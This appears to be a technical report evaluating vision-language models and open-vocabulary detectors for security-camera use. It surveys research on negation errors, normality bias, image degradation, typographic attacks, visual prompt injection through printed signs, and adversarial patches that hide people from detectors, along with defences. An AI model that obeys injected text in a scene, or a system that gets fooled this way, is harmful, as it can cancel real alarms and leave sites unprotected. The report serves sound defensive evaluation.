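Cropping helps with small or distant figures. If software shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 480, a person 60 pixels tall becomes 15 pixels tall, and a tool in that person's hand may vanish. A crop taken at full resolution keeps the detail but may not show which side of a fence the person is on.

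In *Thinking with Cameras*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the type of event in 1,000 surveillance clips, divided equally among ten types. With the whole frame, GPT-5.6-Luna was right in 57.6 per cent of clips and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 59.3 per cent. When the models saw only the central ninth of the frame, accuracy fell to 42.4 and 45.0 per cent. The narrow view could remove the people involved as well as their surroundings, so the drop does not show how much the surroundings alone matter. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained on similar footage reached 75.6 per cent with the whole frame, but it still sometimes described running as walking or overlooked a fall.

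### Searching for something that is absent

A guard who searches for "worker without a helmet" might get workers wearing helmets. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) studies this problem with NegBench, a set of 79,000 test examples covering images, video and medical scans. In one task, a CLIP-style model must pick the correct description of a picture from four options. On pictures from the VOC2007 dataset, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct option described what was present, but only 3 per cent of the time when it described what was absent. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

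CLIP does worse than chance because it matches the nouns and largely ignores the word "not". For a picture that shows a dog but no cat, the correct description is "This image does not include a cat". But "This image does not include a dog" mentions something visible, so its embedding is closer to the picture's. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias.

Larger versions of CLIP, in a range from 86 million to 632 million parameters, were no better at handling negation than smaller ones. SigLIP, the predecessor of the SigLIP2 model in NVIDIA's blueprint, showed no improvement either. Further training on millions of captions containing negation raised accuracy on the multiple-choice task by up to 28 per cent.

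Negation did less harm in ordinary searches. Adding a statement about something absent to each query reduced the share of searches with the right picture in the top five by 6.8 percentage points for OpenAI's CLIP. Most of each query still described what was in the picture, and the model could use that to find it. A query like "fence with no guard" depends much more on the negation.

VLMs also handle negation poorly. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 VLMs on 7,379 two-choice questions containing negation, and accuracy was substantially lower than on the original questions. Within model families, performance first worsened with size and then improved. For an alarm check, it is safer to ask the model "Is the person wearing a helmet?" and let ordinary software act on a "no" than to ask whether the person is not wearing one.

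### Calling a crime normal

*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four open VLMs with 4 to 8 billion parameters, roughly the size a site could run on its own hardware. Each VLM described a clip in words, and a separate language model picked the label that best followed from the description. The clips came from two public datasets. RWF-2000 contains fights and normal activity, and UCF-Crime contains 13 types of crime or accident plus normal videos.

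| Model | Fight or normal: accuracy | Normal clips labelled as fights | 14 classes: accuracy | Normal segments given another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 86.3% | 20.5% | 33.9% | 21.7% |
| NVILA (8B) | 82.5% | 14.0% | 27.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 82.3% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 10.7% |
| VideoLLaMA 3 (7B) | 83.3% | 8.5% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

The models could usually recognise a fight but rarely named the right crime, even when a long video counted as correct if any segment received the right label. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt changed the results unpredictably. False positives on UCF-Crime rose from 22 to 69 per cent for Gemma 3 but fell from 20 to 5 per cent for VideoLLaMA 3. The language model that picked the labels may have caused some of these errors.

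If these models checked the 100 false alerts in the earlier example, the rates on the fight clips suggest that 9 to 25 would remain. The real number could be higher, because false alerts come from clips the detector has already misclassified, which are harder than a random sample of normal video.

Several studies have found that VLMs tend to call unusual scenes normal. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether surveillance clips of one to three seconds showed an anomaly. On three-second clips from the ShanghaiTech collection, with a prompt written by the team, the model's alarms were correct 94 per cent of the time (precision), but it caught only 5 per cent of the anomalous clips (recall).

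Adding a list of events to look for, such as fighting and theft, increased recall to 36 per cent. The best prompt with such a list still missed nearly half of the anomalies, with a recall of 53 per cent and an F1 of 0.64. Longer and more detailed instructions did not reliably help. The improvement from listing events suggests that the model could recognise some of them but did not classify them as anomalous until the prompt named them. This is a drawback for security sites, which use VLMs partly to catch events that nobody listed.

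In *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) call the tendency "normality bias" and attribute it to training data in which safe, common scenes far outnumber crimes. They also argue that asking a model to reason step by step makes the bias worse, but their results only partly support this. Four general reasoning methods raised the F1 score for detecting a crime in UCF-Crime from 40.3 per cent to between 41.6 and 51.7, but lowered the score for naming the crime from 48.3 per cent to between 27.4 and 35.6.

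Poor picture quality contributes too. The same model's detection score was 78.9 per cent on a set of clearer videos, without any of these reasoning methods. Some of those videos came from another source, so sharpness was not the only difference. Yao and colleagues got the opposite result with CHAD. Its videos have higher resolution than ShanghaiTech's, but the best F1 on CHAD was only 0.48. A better camera helps if the model can't identify what is happening, but not if it identifies the event and classifies it as routine.

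The bias towards normal does not affect every model. In the test by Cavasin and colleagues, two of the four models had the opposite problem:

| Model | Frames showing the activity that it flagged | Other frames that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

These figures come from 5,909 frames that the team checked by hand. In the previous section's example, a verifier had to confirm about 84 per cent of true alarms to improve detection. Only InstructBLIP exceeds that rate here, and it would also confirm most false alarms. A real verifier sees several frames and would probably score differently, but there would still be a trade-off between missed events and false alarms.

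Even a model that rarely flags normal footage produces many false alarms if it runs all day. On 50 normal videos, Qwen2.5-VL flagged an average of 0.07 per cent of frames. At one frame per second, a camera produces 86,400 frames a day, so the model would wrongly flag about 60 frames per camera each day for each question it is asked.

The wording of the question also matters. When Cavasin and colleagues asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" a crime, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80 per cent of frames, and the software raised no alert for them. At a high-security site, sending those frames to a guard would be safer.

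More recent and much larger models also differ widely. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PaSBench-Video*, asked 13 models to watch video as it unfolded and warn of an impending accident. On 59 ordinary surveillance clips with no danger, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least one false warning in 96.6 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 28.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 16.9 per cent. The models decided whether to warn every 0.3 seconds, so a 30-second clip gave them about a hundred chances to give a false warning. Across the 13 models, those that gave more correct warnings also tended to give more false ones, with a correlation of 0.64. The best model's first warning was well timed and identified the right danger in only 20 per cent of 481 videos that showed danger.

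*No Place to Hide* (2026) also found that seven leading models differed in how they balanced detecting what was there against reporting what was not. Two Gemini models appear at opposite extremes, with 2.5 Flash Lite missing nearly every anomaly under a general prompt and 3.1 Pro warning about nearly every harmless clip. The tasks were different, so these results do not compare the two models directly. Still, a site cannot infer a model's bias from its maker or its general ability, and needs to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

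### Fog, blur and compression

The condition of the image can also cause errors in open-vocabulary detectors. In *Investigating Robustness of Open-Vocabulary Foundation Object Detectors under Distribution Shifts*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) tested YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT, an early detector adapted from a model trained on images and captions. The tests used two variants of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. COCO-C applies 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity, and COCO-O contains unusual pictures, including scenes in bad weather, paintings, sketches and tattoos.

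Between the original COCO photographs and COCO-O, average precision fell from 26.4 to 16.0 for OWL-ViT, from 39.3 to 23.4 for YOLO-World and from 48.4 to 41.5 for Grounding DINO. These averages are of little use for judging how a detector would do on a security camera, because they give sketches and tattoos as much weight as weather. On the weather pictures alone, YOLO-World scored higher than Grounding DINO, 37.9 to 33.7, although it scored lower overall.

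COCO-C is closer to what goes wrong with video. The table gives average precision at the mildest and the most severe level of damage.

| Damage | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 20.9 → 15.4 | 29.8 → 19.6 | 23.9 → 21.9 |
| Motion blur | 19.4 → 5.5 | 27.9 → 2.8 | 21.8 → 10.6 |
| Low contrast | 21.1 → 2.3 | 29.7 → 1.6 | 23.7 → 11.0 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 22.4 → 4.6 | 28.2 → 2.1 | 21.8 → 12.7 |
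| Pixelation | 24.8 → 8.5 | 23.4 → 0.6 | 23.3 → 9.9 |
| JPEG compression | 27.3 → 13.0 | 24.9 → 2.6 | 24.3 → 14.3 |

YOLO-World scored highest under mild damage in four of the six rows but lowest under severe damage in five. An operator who tests detectors on clean daytime video could therefore choose the one that does worst on severely damaged night video.

Grounding DINO's drop from its undamaged score is hard to interpret. The undamaged score of 48.4 seems to come from the detector's own paper, while the score in this study was 26.1 after only a slight increase in brightness. A difference in set-up is a more plausible cause of the gap than brightness. Comparing mild with severe damage avoids this problem. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the prompt for each picture listed only objects that were in it. A guard's prompt names things that are usually absent, which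 gives the detector more chances to report something that isn't there.

Later work supports the main result. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) also found that YOLO-World's score approached zero under severe noise and pixelation. Its method of adapting the detector to incoming images while it runs recovered part of the loss, particularly under moderate damage. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025) tested six detectors on compressed, noisy, blurred and badly exposed pictures. Severe damage significantly reduced all six scores, though the detectors were sensitive to different kinds of damage. *Robust Onion* (2026) still described the effect of such noise on vision-language models as largely unexplored.

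Errors that occur without an attacker affect how testers should measure an attack. If a detector already misses most people in heavy rain at night, a test in those conditions can't show much about an adversarial patch, and comparing the results with a baseline recorded on a clear afternoon would make the patch look far more effective than it is. Testers need a separate baseline for each condition in which they try an attack.

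## Misleading words in front of the camera

A typographic attack uses readable text in the scene to make a model misinterpret the image. The attacker needs neither a computed pattern nor access to the model. The attack exploits the model's ability to read, which free-text search relies on.

### Why CLIP-style models read

OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, and captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the picture. The caption of a bakery photograph, for example, may include the name over the door. A model that can read the name will match more of these pairs correctly, so training probably strengthens reading as well as object recognition. Both kinds of evidence end up in the same embedding, because the model can compare only that embedding with a caption.

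Lettering on a van moves the van's embedding towards the words it spells. This helps a guard who types "van with text Axis", one of the queries that Axis recommends, but it can also produce a wrong match without any attacker. A search for "ladder" might return the van of a firm with "ladder" in its name, even if the van carries no ladder.

In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI reported that written words could mislead the model. Its researchers had found that some of CLIP's neurons respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and written currency symbols, and the researchers used the symbols to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten text often fooled the model too. OpenAI called these typographic attacks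 and noted that they need "no more technology than pen and paper". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read.

A toy example shows how a word can change a label. Suppose that embeddings have only two directions, perpendicular to each other. The direction $o$ stands for the object in the picture and $w$ for the word written in it, and both have length 1. An image embedding is then a mixture

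$$x=a\,o+b\,w,\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

The image embedding $x$ has a similarity score of $a$ with the text embedding for the object and $b$ with the text embedding for the written word. If $x$ is 0.8 object and 0.6 word, the object scores higher and the model gives the right label. If more conspicuous text changes $x$ to 0.6 object and 0.8 word, the model names the written word instead, although the object looks the same in both pictures and the embedding has turned by only about 16 degrees.

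Text can do harm even when it doesn't change the label. If text lowers the object's score from 1 to 0.8, the label is still right, but an alert with a threshold of 0.9 no longer goes off, and the picture ranks below others that score between 0.8 and 1 in a search. A test that only checks labels can therefore miss damage to alerts and searches. Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, and the embeddings of different words are not exactly perpendicular, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

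### SCAM: photographs with a handwritten label

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs, which nine people took indoors and outdoors with different phones. Each photograph shows an object and a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words or phrases.

Every photograph has two controls. In one, the team covered the writing with the colour of the note, which separates the effect of the text from the effect of the note itself. In the other, they digitally replaced the writing with the same word in a standard typeface.

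The team tested 99 CLIP-style models by comparing each picture with two labels, the object and the written word, and taking the label with the higher similarity score as the answer. They gave 12 VLMs the same two options as a multiple-choice question. Handwriting lowered the accuracy of the CLIP-style models by 26 percentage points on average, and digital text by 36. The VLMs lost about 27 points to handwriting and 24 to digital text. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models, in per cent.

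| Model | Text covered | Handwritten text | Digital text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
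| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

OpenAI's CLIP scored 34 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so it chose the handwritten word over the object about two times in three. OpenAI's original models did much worse than other CLIP-style models of every size, and model size made no noticeable difference.

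Among models with the same design (ViT-B/16), accuracy on the handwritten photographs ranged from 68 to 92 per cent depending on the training data. One comparison fits the explanation that models learn to read from captions. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of web pictures scored 88.7 per cent, but the score fell to 71.2 per cent when the pool was limited to picture-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as a good match. CLIP rates a pair highly when the caption repeats text in the picture, so the filter may have kept a larger share of such pairs. Westerhoff and colleagues say only that the filter seems to pass on the weakness.

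Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that researchers can use digital text in place of handwriting. Their figures support this better for CLIP-style models than for VLMs. Handwriting misled the average CLIP-style model on 359 photographs, and digital text also misled it on 341 of those, or 95 per cent. Handwriting misled the average VLM on 325 photographs, but digital text did so on only 201 of those, or 62 per cent. A site that tests a VLM with digital text alone could miss more than a third of the photographs on which handwriting would mislead the model.

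Vision-language models with larger language models were mostly harder to mislead. All the LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder in the first row of the table, yet the version with 34 billion parameters scored 85 per cent and the two smaller ones scored 58. However, Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model despite being much larger. In a first experiment, the team also gave LLaVA a vision encoder that had done better in the test and kept the rest of the training the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell.

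The 26-point loss does not directly predict how many clips a surveillance system would miss. In SCAM, the written word is always one of the two possible answers. If an alert looks for "person", "ladder" and "van", an unrelated word matches none of these labels, although it may still lower the correct label's score below the threshold. In a search, the effect depends on what else is in the collection. SCAM's photographs also show everyday objects up close, whereas security cameras mostly record people and vehicles at a distance.

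### A simulated robot that fetches the wrong object

Other software often acts on a label without checking it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied the consequences with a simulated household robot that had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to another place. They added stickers with misleading text to the rooms.

Of 1,199 test episodes without stickers, the robot completed 10, and in another 49 it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used just these 59 so that they could attribute a wrong choice to the text. With stickers added, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, or 68 per cent. In 37 cases it took the sticker itself, and in the other three it took a knife because the sticker was visible behind it in the same crop. A security camera's crop of a person can also include a sign in the background.

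The developers' version of the robot does not use CLIP to label objects. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent robots that do. They state that the original detector, Detic, is not vulnerable, but they base this on its design and give no measurement. They also misled EmbCLIP, another team's CLIP-based navigation system, but report no success rate for it. The 68 per cent figure therefore applies to the modified robot, not to household robots in general.

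The error persisted because the robot stored each label in a three-dimensional map and later went back to pick up the object without classifying it again. The single vector that Axis stores for each object can preserve an error in the same way. A vector distorted by lettering stays distorted until someone computes a new one from another crop.

Iranmanesh and Liu propose three changes that leave the vision encoder as it is, though they have not tested them:

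- store a label only after the model has given it from several viewpoints
- treat a crop with printed text as untrusted until another check confirms the label
- classify the object again immediately before acting

A video system could do much the same with several frames or a second camera.

### Switching off the parts of CLIP that read

Dyslexify is the best-known defence that works inside the model. It applies to transformer vision encoders, which cut a picture into small squares and keep a vector for each. An extra vector, the class token, gathers a summary of the whole picture and becomes the embedding. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from the squares into the class token.

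In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry information about written text. They first trained simple classifiers to identify the object and the written word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply in the second half of the model, until the classifier's accuracy on the word exceeded 99 per cent.

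The team then added text to a known part of 10,000 photographs that had contained almost none, and scored each head by the share of its attention that fell on the text:

$$T=\frac{\text{attention on squares with text}}{\text{attention on all squares}}$$

A head that puts 0.3 of its attention on squares with text and 0.2 on the other squares scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The other half of its attention goes to the class token itself. Most heads showed no preference for text, but a few in the second half of the model scored far above the average.

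Dyslexify switches heads off one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting their contribution to the class token to zero. It skips any head whose removal does not help on pictures with misleading text, and it stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by one percentage point. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of five models and 26 of 576 in the largest. Across all five, the share ranged from 4.5 to 10.1 per cent. A separate experiment confirmed that these heads cause the problem. Misleading text worked better when the team turned up these heads' attention to the picture, and less well when they turned it down.

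Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 percentage points on pictures with digitally added text and by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes. It fell by at most 0.7 points on ordinary pictures from the same 100 classes. The largest loss on any other ordinary test was 1.7 points, in telling types of aircraft apart.

The loss of accuracy is much greater for a product that has to read signs. On a standard test of recognising words in pictures, the five modified models lost between 8 and 30 percentage points. One dropped from about 66 per cent to 35.5 per cent when it had to choose from a short list of words. Hufe and colleagues say their modified models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading text. A guard looking for a van by the company name on its side would get worse results with them.

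Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence against misleading text, a program that finds text in the picture and blurs it before CLIP receives the image. On the digital-text pictures, one model scored 46.7 per cent without a defence, 68.8 with Dyslexify and 79.6 with blurring. Blurring scored higher than Dyslexify on all five models and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. However, the blurring program has to process every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no work afterwards. The test text was also clean digital print, which is easier to detect than handwriting in a dark, compressed video.

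Later work has improved on the choice of heads and on when to switch them off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the reading heads largely without labelled pictures. They also offer an adaptive version that switches a head off only when its output is unusually strong:

$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

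Here $\varphi(x)$ is the strength of the head's output for picture $x$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its average and standard deviation on pictures without text, and $\theta$ is a limit that the developer sets. If $\mu$ is 2.0 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, an output strength of 3.5 is three standard deviations above average. With $\theta = 2$, the software would switch the head off for that picture.

The table gives average accuracy over five models, in per cent. The last three columns show results on the sets of photographs with handwritten notes. Defense-Prefix, an older method, leaves the vision encoder unchanged and adds a learned word to each text label.

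| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, adaptive | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 |

The lead over Dyslexify is smaller against the figures that Hufe and colleagues obtained with more data, and it disappears on PAINT. The adaptive version also does not solve the problem of signs. It does little harm on ordinary pictures because few of them contain much text, but a genuine company name on a van can make a reading head respond just as strongly as a misleading label does.

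A product that needs both abilities could store two embeddings of each crop, one from the normal model and one from the version that ignores text. Dyslexify does not change the text encoder, so the software could compare the same query with both embeddings. If a clip ranked high with one and low with the other, the guard would know that text had strongly influenced the match. This would double the storage, and neither team tested it.

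Hufe and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. They consider such a test infeasible because the step-by-step calculation that improves pixel patterns does not work on text. Attackers can still choose words by trial and error, so the defence may protect a site less against a determined attacker than it did in the tests. It may also protect VLMs less, because LLaVA and similar models use the vectors of the individual squares as well as the class token, and Dyslexify does not change the squares' vectors.

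### When the model follows the text as an instruction

Like CLIP, a VLM can mistake a written word for the thing it names. It can also follow the text as an instruction, which is known as visual prompt injection. The language model receives the prompt and the picture as one sequence, so it cannot reliably separate the operator's request from words someone else has put in front of the camera. CLIP cannot fail in this way because it only outputs an embedding and does not follow instructions.

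Asking a VLM for a description as well as a verdict helps a tester work out why it gave a wrong answer. If the VLM describes a person at a fence as something else, it has misjudged the scene, but if it describes the person correctly and still gives the verdict requested by text in front of the camera, it has followed an instruction. However, a VLM can also adjust its description to fit the text.

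Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, measured visual prompt injection on 12 VLMs. They printed instructions, put them up in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs with smart glasses. The models then answered questions a wearer might ask, such as which way the exit was or whether the path ahead was safe. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer followed the printed instructions.

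The injected text succeeded on the safety question in every photograph with the largest Qwen3-VL model and in none with Gemini 3 Flash. Questions that called for a decision were generally more vulnerable than requests to describe people or events. This is relevant to alarm verification, which asks a VLM for a decision.

Four of the models also took part in SCAM, and the two tests give very different impressions of them:

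| Model | SCAM: right answer despite handwritten text | Safety question: injected instruction succeeded | The same, with suspicious text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88% | 69% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 62% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 62% | 12% |

GPT-4o had the best score in SCAM, but in most of the safety photographs it gave the answer the injected text was meant to produce. A good result against misleading labels is therefore weak evidence of resistance to instructions. Larger language models mostly did better in SCAM, while Li and colleagues found larger models generally more susceptible to injection. On the safety question, injection succeeded in 19 per cent of photographs with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and in all of them with the 72-billion-parameter version. A larger model may be better both at telling an object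 from a word beside it and at following instructions, including injected ones. Larger models were not always more susceptible, however. On the question about the exit, the text misled GPT-4o-mini in 27 per cent of photographs but never misled GPT-4o.

The exact success rates should be treated with caution. The paper's abstract gives 60 per cent as the highest rate in real settings, but the results include several rates of 100 per cent. Most of the rates appear to be based on 26 photographs each, so one photograph would shift a rate by about four percentage points. The results also lack a baseline for the same scenes without added text. The makers of the tested models have since released newer ones, so a site should test the model it will use.

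### Removing instructions before the model sees them

The blurring in the last column of the table comes from a defence that Li and colleagues call TaCo-Guard. A text-recognition program finds and reads all text in the picture. A separate language model then scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction. The software blurs the pieces that score above a set limit and passes the picture to the VLM.

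With the largest Qwen3-VL model, this reduced the success rate on the safety question from 100 to 15 per cent, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88 to 8 per cent. Unlike blurring all text, the selective approach mostly leaves ordinary signs readable. However, it may also leave a misleading label in the picture if the label is a plain noun, which does not look like an instruction. Blurring all text protects against both kinds of attack but makes it impossible to search for a company name.

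The defence depends on two more models. If the text-recognition program misses text that the VLM can read, that text stays unblurred. The language model that does the scoring also has to read the attacker's words, and might misjudge them. For these reasons, Li and colleagues tried a second defence inside the vision encoder. It compares the vectors of the original picture with those of the blurred one and moves the vectors that differ most back towards the blurred version. They tested it on only two models and one task, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 35 to 8 per cent on one model and from 4 per cent to 0 on the other.

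Buyers should check what a supplier means by protection against visual prompt injection, because some researchers use the term for tiny changes to pixel values that contain no readable text. *AVERT* (2026) describes a defence against that kind of attack and reports a better balance of protection and usefulness than two older methods. Its results do not show whether the defence would stop a VLM from following instructions on a printed sign.

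### Text at the distance of a security camera

Both kinds of attack require text that the model can read. In the smart-glasses photographs, distance mattered more than lighting or viewing angle. When the camera moved from 1 to 2.5 metres away, the success rate fell from 67 to 29 per cent for the largest Qwen3-VL model and from 26 per cent to zero for GPT-4o. In the robot study, the stickers had no measurable effect in the 19 episodes where the attack failed, which Iranmanesh and Liu attributed to poor visibility. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) likewise found that text lost much of its effect on four VLMs when it was too small or heavily degraded, though they used digital images of harmful requests.

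Security cameras usually watch from much further away than smart glasses, but many have long lenses and high resolution, so those distances don't carry over directly. Whether the model can read a piece of text depends on the image it receives. Text that a guard can read in the recording may be illegible to the VLM if the software shrinks each frame, but may stay legible in a full-resolution crop. A sharper camera or a model that accepts larger images can therefore reduce ordinary errors but also make more text readable. Sites should repeat the test for misleading text after such an upgrade.

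Guards can often see the text that a model reads, and someone holding up a written message at a perimeter fence would attract attention. This offers some protection when a guard looks at the video, but none when software acts on the model's answer alone. Li and colleagues also showed that people can overlook or fail to understand text that a VLM reads, so guards will not notice every case.

The order of the steps in a system limits the damage that misleading text can do. Fence and motion sensors do not process text, and a closed-set detector does not compare the picture with words, so text in the scene cannot undo a detection that one of them has already made. The text can still affect later steps, and if a VLM's answer can cancel the alarm, the site may lose the benefit of the earlier detection.

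In Axis's search, misleading text may lower a crop's rank in the results of a free-text query, but it does not stop the camera from making the crop, and the guard can still use the older search with fixed classes. NVIDIA's real-time alerts are more exposed because no detector comes before the VLM, so text that misleads the VLM may prevent an alert.

Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World may be less sensitive to text in the image because they do not use CLIP's vision encoder, which contains the reading heads. However, neither SCAM nor the robot study tested these detectors, so an evaluator should not assume that they are safe.

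A brief search of research papers found no test of misleading text on surveillance footage. The nearest was a test on general video, *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026). It uses 6,057 samples in which a video has no added text, text that matches the events, or text that contradicts them, with questions about actions, objects, positions and the order of events. Qi and colleagues report that VLMs consistently answered according to the contradictory text and ignored what the video showed. They also built a model with separate encoders for on-screen text and for the scene, so that it can detect when the two disagree and still read the text.

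That test overlaid the text on every frame, like a subtitle, so the result does not show how a VLM would respond to a sign in the scene that is visible only from some angles. But recorders often overlay the camera's name, the date and the time on the video, and a name that describes what normally happens at a place could also influence a VLM's answer. A site can check this by running the same clips with and without the overlay.

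Researchers could fill the gap with existing material, such as the surveillance clips and prompts that Benschop and colleagues used. Each clip would need a version without text, one with unrelated text and one with misleading text. The version with unrelated text would show whether lettering disturbs the model even when it isn't misleading, which matters at an industrial site where signs, vehicles and work clothes carry words. Some of the clips should show real text filmed through the site's own type of camera, because for VLMs the effect of digital text on an individual picture was a poor predictor of the effect of handwriting.

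## Adversarial patches against open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to disturb a model's output. It is as visible as the lettering in a typographic attack but contains no text. A neural network adds up small contributions from all over the picture, and the attacker computes a pattern whose contributions push the result in one direction. Computing the pattern usually requires a copy of the model, and anyone can download the public ones.

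Researchers also use the word "adversarial" for changes spread so thinly over a whole frame that nobody notices them. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, the two kinds of attack have different limits:

$$\text{faint change: } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel}\qquad\text{patch: } \delta_i=0 \text{ outside the patch}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the change to an amount too small for people to see. Such a faint change affects every pixel slightly, while a patch can change pixels strongly, but only in one area. Making faint changes normally requires access to the video signal, so they are not evasion as defined here. When a supplier advertises "adversarial robustness", the buyer should ask whether the supplier tested against faint changes, patches or both.

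### Where a patch acts

A detector determines whether a region contains an object and assigns the object a label, and a patch can interfere with both. Many closed-set detectors combine the two results in one confidence score for "person", which the patch lowers.

An open-vocabulary detector scores each region by how well it matches the prompt. Grounding DINO uses this match first to choose 900 candidate positions and then to label the boxes. A patch that weakens the match could therefore keep a person from being chosen as a candidate, or push a chosen person's score below the detection threshold.

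A patch can also act earlier, on the features the vision encoder produces. A transformer encoder passes information between all parts of an image, so a patch in one place can change the features for the rest. In free-text search, the stored embedding stays distorted, as it does with misleading lettering. In a VLM, the distorted features reach the language model, which may leave the person out of its description.

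### A direct test of person detection

A brief search of research papers found only one evaluation of open-vocabulary person detectors against patches. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review that includes its own robustness benchmark for such detectors, tested them on 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, fog and snow.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared the effects of adversarial patches on three closed-set detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five VLMs small enough to run near a camera. They had full access to each model and computed a separate patch for each one. They added the patches digitally to photographs that each showed one person, and did not print any.

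A patch also hides part of the person, which can cause a miss by itself. Liang and colleagues therefore put a plain grey square in the same place and counted only the pictures in which the model still found the person:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{people found with the grey square but missed with the patch}}{\text{people found with the grey square}}$$

A person counts as found if the overlap between a box and the person is at least half of the total area they cover together.

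The table gives success rates as percentages, and the share of people for whom the model returned no box. The street pictures come from Waymo's driving data, which Liang and colleagues did not use to compute the patches.

| Model | Everyday pictures | No box | Street pictures | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (closed-set) | 78.3 | 72.8 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| YOLO26s (closed-set) | 65.3 | 62.2 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
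| RT-DETRv2 (closed-set) | 61.9 | 53.5 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| YOLO-World (open-vocabulary) | 18.2 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny (open-vocabulary) | 63.6 | 49.4 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| Grounding DINO, Base (open-vocabulary) | 54.9 | 29.9 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (VLM) | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-2B (VLM) | 57.7 | 56.7 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (VLM) | 20.1 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
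| PaliGemma 2-3B (VLM) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B (VLM) | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

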